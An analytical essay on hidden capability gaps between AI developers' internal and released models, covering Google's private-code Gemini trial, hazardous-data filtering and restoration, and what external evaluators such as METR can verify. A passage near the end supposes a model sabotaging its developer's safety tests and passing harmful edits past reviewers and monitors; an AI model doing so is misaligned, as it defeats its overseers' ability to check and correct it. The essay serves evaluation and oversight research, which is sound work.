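The average gain across the nine coding benchmarks is just under 3%. The most surprising result is that the lead on Google's own software tasks is no larger than the lead on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code, even though training on a trillion tokens about Google's systems should help most with those systems. The prompts in the internal tests may include the relevant code, so that a model would not need to remember it, but Kini and colleagues do not describe the tests in enough detail to tell.

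Results differ between answer formats as much as they do anywhere else in the table. Both the edit-block and unified-diff versions of Aider test code editing, yet the internal model gained 13% on the edit-block version and lost 6% on the unified-diff version. Kini and colleagues attribute the gain to the code-review data, in which each comment refers to a particular block of code. They suspect the loss comes from the strict layout of unified diffs. A lead of 4% or 5% on any of these tests could therefore be partly due to format.

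They also conclude that the model kept its general reasoning ability, and describe the changes on Humanity's Last Exam and the olympiad questions as marginal. The 16% drop on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to call marginal, since it is the largest change in either direction. It may be only a few points if Gemini's score was low to begin with (a fall from 20% to 16.8% would give the same ratio). The exam asks about obscure academic subjects, which a modest amount of replay may have barely covered.

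The paper gives only ratios, so nobody outside Google can calculate the capability gap in percentage points. The meaning of a ratio also depends on the starting score. If Gemini first solved 50% of Google's software tasks, a ratio of 1.05 means its score rose to 52.5% and its failures fell by 5%. If it first solved 90%, the same ratio means its score rose to 94.5% and its failures fell by nearly half.

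### Results in daily work

In September 2025 the team compared the models in everyday work by randomly assigning 29,000 developers to Gemini for Google or ordinary Gemini, without telling them which they had. It analysed seven full working days of use. Most of the developers used the model as an agent in their code editor, where it could plan a task, edit several files and correct its mistakes after running tests. The Pro versions accounted for 97% of use.

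| Measure | Change with Gemini for Google |
|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Blocks of generated code accepted | +4.5% |
| Lines of generated code accepted | +4.5% |
| Submitted code changes that used the agent | +11% to +14% |
| Accepted code surviving into the final submission | +16.8% |

Developers accepted 4.5% more of the internal model's code, which is consistent with its 4% to 5% lead on Google's own tests. Accepting code, much like scoring a benchmark, is a judgement on a single piece of output. The differences are larger in measures that follow a task for longer.

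Small advantages can grow over a long task. Suppose a request needs eight steps, each step succeeds with probability q, and the developer has to ask again whenever any step fails. The chance that an attempt succeeds is q⁸, and the average number of attempts is

1 / q⁸

If q is 0.90, the average is 2.32 attempts. If q is 0.93, it is 1.79, which is 23% fewer. So an improvement of about 3% per step is enough to produce the reduction Google saw. These numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows that a 5% lead on a benchmark and a 23% reduction in iterations can both be correct.

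The gains in acceptance and survival also multiply. If developers were 4.5% more likely to accept the internal model's code, and the code they accepted was 16.8% more likely to survive, then each line the model proposed was about 22% more likely to reach the final submission (1.045 × 1.168 ≈ 1.22).

The developers' comments suggest where the weaker model went wrong. Ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns to get Google's internal build rules and imports right. (An import is the line that tells a program which library to use.) Such a mistake may affect only one line, so it would barely change the score in an evaluation that compares the model's answer with an engineer's, but the code won't build until somebody corrects it. Kini and colleagues found that tests based on running the code often failed to reflect how satisfied developers were, and added ratings by other AI models and data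 from live use.

Average time per turn fell by only 8.9%, much less than the 23% figure, so each iteration took about 19% longer than before. It is also unclear what the team counted, because the paper refers both to fewer iterations within a turn and to fewer conversational turns. These differ when an agent works through many steps between user messages.

Developers may also have used the agent for changes they would otherwise have made by hand, so more changes made with it need not mean more work done. Johnston and Tang measured total output when they tested an earlier tool that suggests repairs for broken builds. They gave it to half of Google's developers for 11 weeks. Those developers submitted about 2% more changes than the others and spent about 2% less time coding each one. The experiment compared having a tool with not having it, so it didn't measure the value of private training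 data. It does show that an effect can look much smaller when measured across everything a developer submits.

### How far to trust the trial

Random assignment and the large number of users make it unlikely that the differences arose by chance, and Kini and colleagues describe them as statistically significant. But they publish no confidence intervals, and they say the trial was large enough to detect an effect on most, but not all, of the key measures.

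The blinding was imperfect. Some people in the control group, who had ordinary Gemini, complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. Their reactions are good evidence that the difference was noticeable. These users had worked with the internal model before the trial, so for them the experiment measured the effect of taking it away. They may have learned to write requests that suited it, and they had only a week to adjust.

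Habits like these can affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues saw developers accept more of Smart Paste's suggestions over time, even though the model had not changed, because they had learned that a nearly correct suggestion was still worth taking. If the same happened with Gemini for Google, part of its lead in the trial came from familiarity.

The workarounds could have biased the result in the other direction. If control users regained access to the internal model and the team still counted them as controls, the trial understated the difference. Kini and colleagues do not say how many users succeeded or how they counted those users in the analysis.

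The people who ran the trial had also built the model, so they had an interest in its success. Their figures may still be right, and a team trying to flatter its model would probably not have published the Humanity's Last Exam result. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Google keeps the model, the training data and the usage logs confidential.

The comparison was also out of date when it appeared. Gemini 3 already existed, but the team used 2.5 Pro because that was the version for which it had the most complete internal benchmark data. A better base model might gain less from private data, though the limited evidence from Tencent does not show this. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, training on private code added 19.7 points to the score of the smallest model in one family and 22.4 points to the score of the largest, which had 14 times as many parameters. Both models were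 much smaller than Gemini, so the pattern may not hold at Gemini's size.

### The case studies

Kini and colleagues also describe several projects in which Google used a model trained on the company's code. The original reports show that earlier versions did much of this work, although Kini and colleagues write as though the same model did all of it. The name Gemini for Google therefore covers a series of models, and these projects are not further evidence about the model in the trial.

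Apart from the migration of advertising IDs described earlier, the largest example is an update of old test files to a newer version of JUnit, a standard library for testing Java programs. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report that the model helped Google convert 5,359 files in three months, and that about 87% of the code it wrote was committed unchanged. They say that their article is not a research study and does not compare their approach with others.

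Google engineers were also replacing an outdated public library for handling dates and times, a project still unfinished when they wrote about it. The model's ordinary training had covered both the old library and its replacement, so the engineers only had to add a file of Google's own conversion functions to the prompt. Gemini without the extra training on Google's code might have done nearly as well, since that file was the only private information needed.

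ECO, a system that finds and rewrites inefficient code, is even further removed from the trial. In *ECO*, Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025) used a fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro 1.0 for all their evaluations. By the time they wrote, Google had adopted more than 6,400 of ECO's changes and had to reverse fewer than 0.5% of them. Much of this success was due to the rest of the system, which identified the code that used the most computing time, ran the tests and sent each change to a human reviewer. In small controlled tests, a human expert usually produced faster code than the model. Lin and colleagues argue that the model did not have to match an expert because it could cover far more code.

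Smart Paste comes closest to showing a need for private training. Nguyen and colleagues first tried existing models and found the results too uneven for a tool that must respond in a fraction of a second. They then fine-tuned a small Gemini that had already trained on Google's code. Developers accept 45% of its suggestions, but this figure depends heavily on the tool's design. When the team kept each suggestion on screen for at least two seconds, so that moving the cursor no longer dismissed it at once, acceptance rose by 30.4%, nearly seven times the gain that the trial found for Gemini for Google.

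### Whether retrieval would have done as well

The most important missing comparison is with retrieval, which Kini and colleagues left out of their article, citing brevity. An ordinary model that can look up Google's code might do as well as one trained on it. If so, withheld training data matters less than the trial suggests, because a company could give any public model the same knowledge by letting it read the files.

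Studies elsewhere disagree. At Tencent, Wang and colleagues used the same 120,000 private files both to train models and as a library for retrieval, then asked the models to predict the next line of unseen files. These are the average shares of lines that six small models predicted exactly:

| Method | Lines predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| No access to private code | 24.8% |
| Training | 44.2% |
| Best retrieval method | 53.8% |
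| Training and retrieval together | 57.4% |

Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. They tested small models on two private repositories and measured how many characters a developer would have to change to correct each suggestion. For function calls in a large C++ database program, one model's suggestions needed 84 character changes with neither retrieval nor training, 82 with retrieval and 42 after training, not counting surplus text at the end. Training also taught the models to stop in the right place, which retrieval did not.

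Differences in retrieval method may explain much of the disagreement. Tencent's best results came from BM25, a simple keyword search. Another method, based on a neural network called CodeBERT, did no better than picking files at random. IBM searched with a general-purpose language tool not designed for code, so it may have compared good training with poor retrieval. Its tests were also small, with 80 function calls from the database program. Retrieval did slightly better than training on some other kinds of code.

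Training has an advantage over retrieval in tools that have to respond quickly. Adding five retrieved pieces of code to each request cut the speed of Tencent's models by 78%, whereas the trained models ran at full speed. Such a slowdown would be impractical for Smart Paste, which answers in about a third of a second, but acceptable for an agent that spends minutes on a task.

Google offers outside customers retrieval. Its guide *Code Customization with Gemini Code Assist Enterprise* explains how a company can let Gemini index its private code, and says this does not allow Gemini to "broadly train" on that code. Google's own engineers have a model trained on their code, but the published evidence does not show how much better off they are than a customer who uses the index.

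The answer could matter because, in the Tencent figures, training added 19.4 points for models with no other access to the private code, but only 3.7 points on top of the best retrieval. The control group in Google's trial probably falls between these two cases. Ordinary Gemini must have seen some of Google's code as it worked, because an agent has to read the files it edits, but Kini and colleagues do not say how well it could search the rest.

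## Dangerous-knowledge data left out of public models

Developers also leave data out of public models because people could use the knowledge to cause harm. The data is mostly technical writing about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sometimes about hacking. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same virology can help someone make a vaccine or cause an outbreak.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a public model's training data creates a capability gap only if the developer trains an internal model on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company filtered weapons-related text out of the training data for GPT-4o, a commercial model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused those filters for gpt-oss, which anyone can download. Both models lack whatever the filters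 caught, so the filters create no gap between them.

### How a filter works

A filter usually relies on a classifier, a small model that checks each training document for hazardous content and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold, deletes the documents that score above it and trains a model from scratch on the rest, often adding other text to replace what was deleted.

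Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. It usually also reduces precision, the share of deleted documents that really are hazardous. High precision is difficult when hazardous text is rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and a filter catches 98% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. It deletes 980 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is

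980 / (980 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

The harmless documents that filtering removes tend to be about ordinary biology and chemistry, because these most resemble the dangerous material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that overly aggressive filtering at Anthropic did most of its damage in these subjects.

They compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules, but running it over the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model. When they combined the two, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the artificial documents they had used to rank the classifiers did not resemble real training data closely enough.

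O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered in two stages to keep computation below 1% of that used for training. A search for suspicious terms cleared about 91% of documents, and a classifier checked only the rest. In the mid-training data, the search flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier confirmed 4.96% of the total, so using the search alone would have removed nearly twice as much. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of O'Brien's filter at 44% and its recall at 98%.

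### What filtered models lose

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from unfiltered data and the others from filtered data. The team tested them on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to weapons of mass destruction.

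O'Brien and colleagues found a flaw in the test: always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the biology questions, against 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of unrelated knowledge.

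Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above random guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The raw drop is 2.9 points. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much a filter would remove from a large commercial model.

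Filtering probably weakens larger models more in the filtered subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical tokens while training models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth, and both effects grew with model size.

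Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of different sizes with and without viral proteins and measured how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

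*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) suggests why withholding data affects larger models more. A small model improves on specialist text mainly by learning general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns the specialist facts, for which it needs the missing documents. If this holds at commercial scale, an unfiltered internal model could have a larger lead over the public one on hazardous subjects than any of these experiments measured.

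Besides reusing the GPT-4o filters, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. It did not do this for o4-mini, a commercial model with similar general ability, so it expected o4-mini to do better on biology. Wallace's team trained o4-mini to stop refusing dangerous questions so that the comparison would be fair, and found that the two models performed about equally well. The models differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that halving a dataset does much less than removing it, because a fact that appears in many documents will usually still appear in some of those that remain.

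### Putting the knowledge back

Further training can restore much of what a filter removed. O'Brien's filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had originally trained on, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not very much. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. Restoring their own largest protein model cost at most about $80.

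These prices assume that somebody already has suitable text. O'Brien's team argues that getting this text is the real obstacle, since the WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. An outsider would have to find or write the missing material, but a developer that filtered its own training data can keep a copy of what it removed. Filtering is therefore a fairly strong safeguard against outsiders, but it does little to stop the developer from making a more knowledgeable version for itself.

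A model given the withheld data only after pretraining might still fall short of one that had it from the start. Shilov's team cites evidence, consistent with *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, that adding data after pretraining can be less effective than including it earlier.

A newer method makes the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting such text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The method would also raise a developer's own cost of restoring the knowledge, though a large company could still afford 20 times a small sum.

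Filtering training data may leave some of the targeted knowledge in a model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical tool could still use the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations about as well as it could with an unfiltered model. Testing only what a filtered model writes could therefore overstate how much knowledge it lacks.

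Retrieval also gets around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. This was an easy test because each summary contained the answer. A harder task might require background knowledge that no single document supplies.

O'Brien's team points out that a company could deliberately use retrieval to give a filtered model access to a restricted library only for trusted users. The company's staff could then get hazardous answers that the public could not, even though everyone used the same weights and no model had trained on the library.

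### Training knowledge into removable parts

Training both a filtered and an unfiltered model from scratch requires two pretraining runs. A family of methods called gradient routing avoids the second run by steering hazardous knowledge into a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

Shilov's team, working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, divided a model's weights into a small set reserved for hazardous knowledge, θ_forget, and a much larger set for everything else, θ_retain. When the model trained on a document labelled hazardous, they cancelled the update to the larger set:

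∇θ_retain = 0

Only the reserved weights, θ_forget, could learn from the dangerous text. The researchers switched these weights off for some of the harmless text so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set θ_forget to zero to produce the safer version. A copy saved just before that step still had the dangerous knowledge.

The test used biology articles from Wikipedia and a model of 254 million parameters. The safer version needed as much further training to recover the lost biology as a model trained on strictly filtered data, and seven times as much as one whose biology knowledge researchers had tried to suppress after training. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%.

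It was also less affected by labelling mistakes. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, the team left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and the safer version learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from about one million. The reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so they absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish too. With an ordinary filter, the model learns fully from every document the filter misses.

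Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every layer, so that a layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main part of the layer, each other Eᵢ is the module for one subject, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main part always stays on. With four modules, a developer can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions from a single training run.

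The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for "a niche or proprietary codebase". Developers could therefore use the same method to withhold proprietary knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. A company could train once on its own source code, keep the module containing that knowledge for its engineers and delete it from the weights it releases.

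The results closely matched those of separately filtered models in tests on models of up to five billion parameters, and producing five versions took a fifth of the training compute. But Roland's team ran only one experiment at each of the two largest sizes and did not test how post-training affects the separation. They also expect that large developers may avoid the method because it is complicated to build. Anthropic supplied some of the computing power and two of its employees were co-authors, so the company knows about the technique, but nothing cited here shows that it has trained a Claude model this way.

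### Whether anyone keeps an unfiltered twin

None of the works cited here shows a commercial developer using an unfiltered twin of a filtered release, meaning a model built in the same way but with the hazardous data left in. There are several near cases:

| Models compared | Difference in training data | Who can use the one with more data |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models | Text related to biological threats | Anyone, by download |
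| Chen and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models | Text related to weapons | Presumably only Anthropic |
| gpt-oss and o4-mini | Several biology datasets, roughly halved for gpt-oss | OpenAI's customers |
| gpt-oss and OpenAI's retrained copy of it | Biology data added to the copy | Only OpenAI |

The last row is a confirmed case of an internal model with hazardous knowledge that its public release lacks. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace's team modified a copy to show what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. They trained it on public and internal biology datasets, taught it to use a web browser better and removed its refusals. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version fell below the "High"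 risk level. OpenAI did not release the copy but published its scores, so outsiders know roughly how large the gap was.

Anthropic has also trained a model on harmful documents. Chen and colleagues used it for one of the six classifiers, which flagged any text that the model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They built the model as a detector and do not describe anyone using it to answer questions.

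Claude Opus 4.7 is a commercial case that comes fairly close. Anthropic released it in April 2026, shortly after restricting its stronger Mythos Preview model. ITPro quotes the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training, an area where Mythos Preview did well. Anthropic did not say in that statement whether it removed data or used some other method, and the two models were not otherwise identical.

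Developers publish too little for outsiders to rule out a private model trained on the data withheld from a public one. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the training data for Gemma 3, which anyone can download. O'Brien's team lists Google among several developers that mention such filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how. Without those details, nobody outside Google can tell whether it trained Gemini on material that it left out of Gemma's training data.

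### Restricting use instead

In June 2026, Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Training data therefore can't explain any difference between them. Anthropic may have filtered data for both, but *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods among the things the company did not disclose.

Restricting use lets a developer decide after training who gets the knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including network defenders and infrastructure operators. Anthropic could give them, or outside evaluators, access to the knowledge by lifting safeguards, without training a second model. If it had filtered the training data, it would have had to restore the missing knowledge first.

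The disadvantage of restricting use is that the knowledge stays in the weights. A user who gets around the safeguards can reach it, and Rathi and Radford note that ways to do so are often easy to find. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the classifiers. Filtering the training data is therefore more useful for models that people can download, while restricting use suits a company that sells access and wants to keep serving specialists.

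## What external evaluations can and cannot show about internal models

An external evaluation is a test of a model by someone other than its developer. People often take a public release's score as an estimate of the developer's own capability. That estimate is reliable only if the evaluator tested a model as good as the developer's best, on tasks like the developer's own, with tools like those its staff use.

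Let S(M, D, T) be the score of model M on tasks D with tools T. An outsider measures the public release on outside tasks with outside tools, but a judgement about risk inside the company needs the internal model's score on internal tasks with internal tools. The difference,

S(int, D_in, T_in) − S(pub, D_out, T_out)

is the sum of three changes:

| Change | Size |
|---|---|
| Tasks | S(pub, D_in, T_out) − S(pub, D_out, T_out) |
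| Model | S(int, D_in, T_out) − S(pub, D_in, T_out) |
| Tools | S(int, D_in, T_in) − S(int, D_in, T_out) |

The capability gap is the difference in performance between the internal and public models on the company's own tasks. The gap is hidden if outsiders can't measure it with the access they have.

Differences in tasks, training data and tools can partly cancel out. Suppose a public release solves 80% of outside tasks but only 50% of a company's own, because it wasn't trained on the company's libraries. Training on private code raises that to 75%, and internal tools raise it to 85%. The outsider's estimate of 80% then happens to be only 5 points too low. An outsider who obtained the company's tasks but could run only the public release would estimate 50%, which is 35 points too low. More realistic tests can therefore make the estimate worse if the evaluator can't test the internal model.

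### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a well-documented case of a test result that belonged to a different model from the one people received. The announcement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, credited "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to that site compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and on the usual scale a model rated R_A beats one rated R_B with probability

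1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

The Maverick that people could download was a different version from the one with that score. Within days LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said, in a message Willison quoted, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) observed that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came 32nd when LMArena added it.

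Meta had labelled its LMArena entry experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. There is also no sign that withheld data was involved, since Meta said it had tuned the model for chat. The error was the opposite of the one a hidden gap would cause, because people overestimated the public release. But LMArena could correct it only because it could run the version Meta had released. Outsiders cannot make that check on a model a company keeps to itself.

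External evaluators sometimes get to test internal models, though usually early versions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI, tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations the following month.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results on more than a hundred software tasks. One way to write such a curve is

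p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR put the time horizon of the early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that its tasks at the time could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The formula suggests why the interval was so wide. If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of 8.5 hours solves 35% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a time horizon of 55 hours solves 77%. With only ten tasks of that length, this is the difference between three or four successes and about eight, so a few lucky runs could move the estimate a long way. (The values for β and the number of tasks are invented.)

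METR added the result, labelled "early", to its public chart on 8 May. The copy that Anthropic's partners used may have been better than this early checkpoint. In June, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally beat the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Some of that gap may reflect improvements made to Mythos Preview before it reached Anthropic's partners.

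The 38 tasks did not give the quick upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities that METR had hoped for. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR would have needed to build more hard tasks to find its limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

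Even METR's record of public models is incomplete. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it cautioned readers not to treat its results as a full list of the most capable models.

### Why outside tasks miss private knowledge

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both humans and models. METR points out that most real work draws on context, such as earlier conversations or familiarity with an existing codebase. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could finish in two hours.

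Self-contained tests are a sensible way to compare public models, but they leave out the main thing a model learns from private code, which is how the company's own systems behave. Suppose a job takes a new engineer eight hours, seven of them spent working out how the company's build system behaves. A colleague who already knows the system needs one hour. A model trained on the company's code would resemble the colleague, but a self-contained test gives it no chance to use what it knows, so it may score about the same as an otherwise identical public model.

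Clean tasks can also make a model look more useful than it would be inside a company. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. An outsider's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and withheld data is only one reason.

A small lead, such as Gemini for Google's 5% on SWE-bench Verified, is hard to detect even on tasks where it exists. Suppose that an outsider could run both Google models once on 500 public tasks, and that Gemini for Google solved 73.5% and ordinary Gemini 70%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

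√(0.735 × 0.265 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 2.8 points

The 3.5-point lead is only 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large, in that direction, about 11% of the time. Repeated runs would help confirm the lead but would not show whether it is larger on Google's own code.

More open-ended tests come closer to the work of a research team. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

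METR's results are evidence that public models still lack research judgement, but they may be weaker evidence about a developer's internal models. A good evaluation has to add something to those a team already has, so it helps the designer to know what the team has tried and why some of it failed. The models METR tested had presumably never trained on METR's internal notes. An AI developer could train a model on years of its own notes and failed experiments, but nobody has published a test of how much that would help.

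External tests and internal use can also differ in the tools available to the model. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, software that lets the model use a computer and manages its steps. Before the main test, METR tries different scaffolds on a small set of tasks so that a poor choice doesn't hold the model back. But METR can't use a scaffold that only the developer has, or connect the model to private documents that METR has no right to see.

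### Why some risks depend on the developer's own code

A model's performance on its developer's own code matters a great deal for assessing two risks that arise inside the company, but hardly at all for whether the model could help a stranger write malware.

A model could sabotage its developer's work, for example by weakening a safety test. To succeed, it would have to change real code without breaking the build or alarming a reviewer. A model that gets the company's imports wrong would soon draw attention. Training on the company's private code makes honest edits fit in better and could also help harmful edits pass, although Kini and colleagues did not test this. The developer could train its monitoring models on the same code, which might cancel the advantage. An outsider who tests only public models in an imitation codebase can't measure either effect.

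Automated AI research, where a model does enough of the developer's research to speed up the creation of its successors, happens in the company's own systems. A model has to launch training runs, interpret the logs and modify code that several teams share. A public model with excellent general skills might waste much of its time on unfamiliar tools that an internal model with the same general skills would already know. Anthropic defines the capability by whether a model could replace one of its own entry-level researchers.

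### What evaluators receive before a release

Evaluators now often see a model before the public does, along with some private information about it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee who studies AI's effect on research. It could also query the model through the API for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's information and supplemented it with a few of its own tests.

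The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September used a window of the same length. METR (2026) gave the model five tasks and tried to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

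Ten business days is a short time for an external evaluation. A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and METR says it typically takes at least one to two weeks, including time to fix broken tasks and check for cheating. An evaluator who finds something odd near the end may have no time to investigate it.

Evaluation results also take time to appear. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but published them on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. It had tested an early snapshot, which it judged substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

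An evaluator who tests a model through an API sees its answers but not its training data, so a general model and a specialised version of it could look alike on self-contained tasks. If a developer offered the general model for testing while its engineers used the specialised one, the evaluator would have to learn this from the developer. Nothing in METR's accounts suggests that Anthropic did this. To rule it out, an evaluator needs documents or staff interviews as well as access to the model.

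### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much private documents can add to an external evaluation and how much they can still leave uncertain. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. The review explains that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

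The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. Staff who used the model could draw on how well it handled the company's own code, which no public benchmark measures. But METR found the survey too weak to support the conclusion. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported complete agreement.

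Five participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the results, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. It also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no, an error that no outsider could have found from the public report alone. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

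METR had further doubts about the method. Staff could see from the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a stricter safety level, which might have influenced their answers. METR's earlier trials had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. And Anthropic had considered only full automation, although research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

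For this assessment, METR received a private supplement with an internal review of the risk report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, and the survey questions. It also had material from its March review of an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's list of evidence does not mention a description of the model's training data.

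Work on the May review took over seven weeks. Anthropic shared the supplement on 6 March, and METR sent its objections on 25 March and delivered both versions on 27 April. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but it made no redactions.

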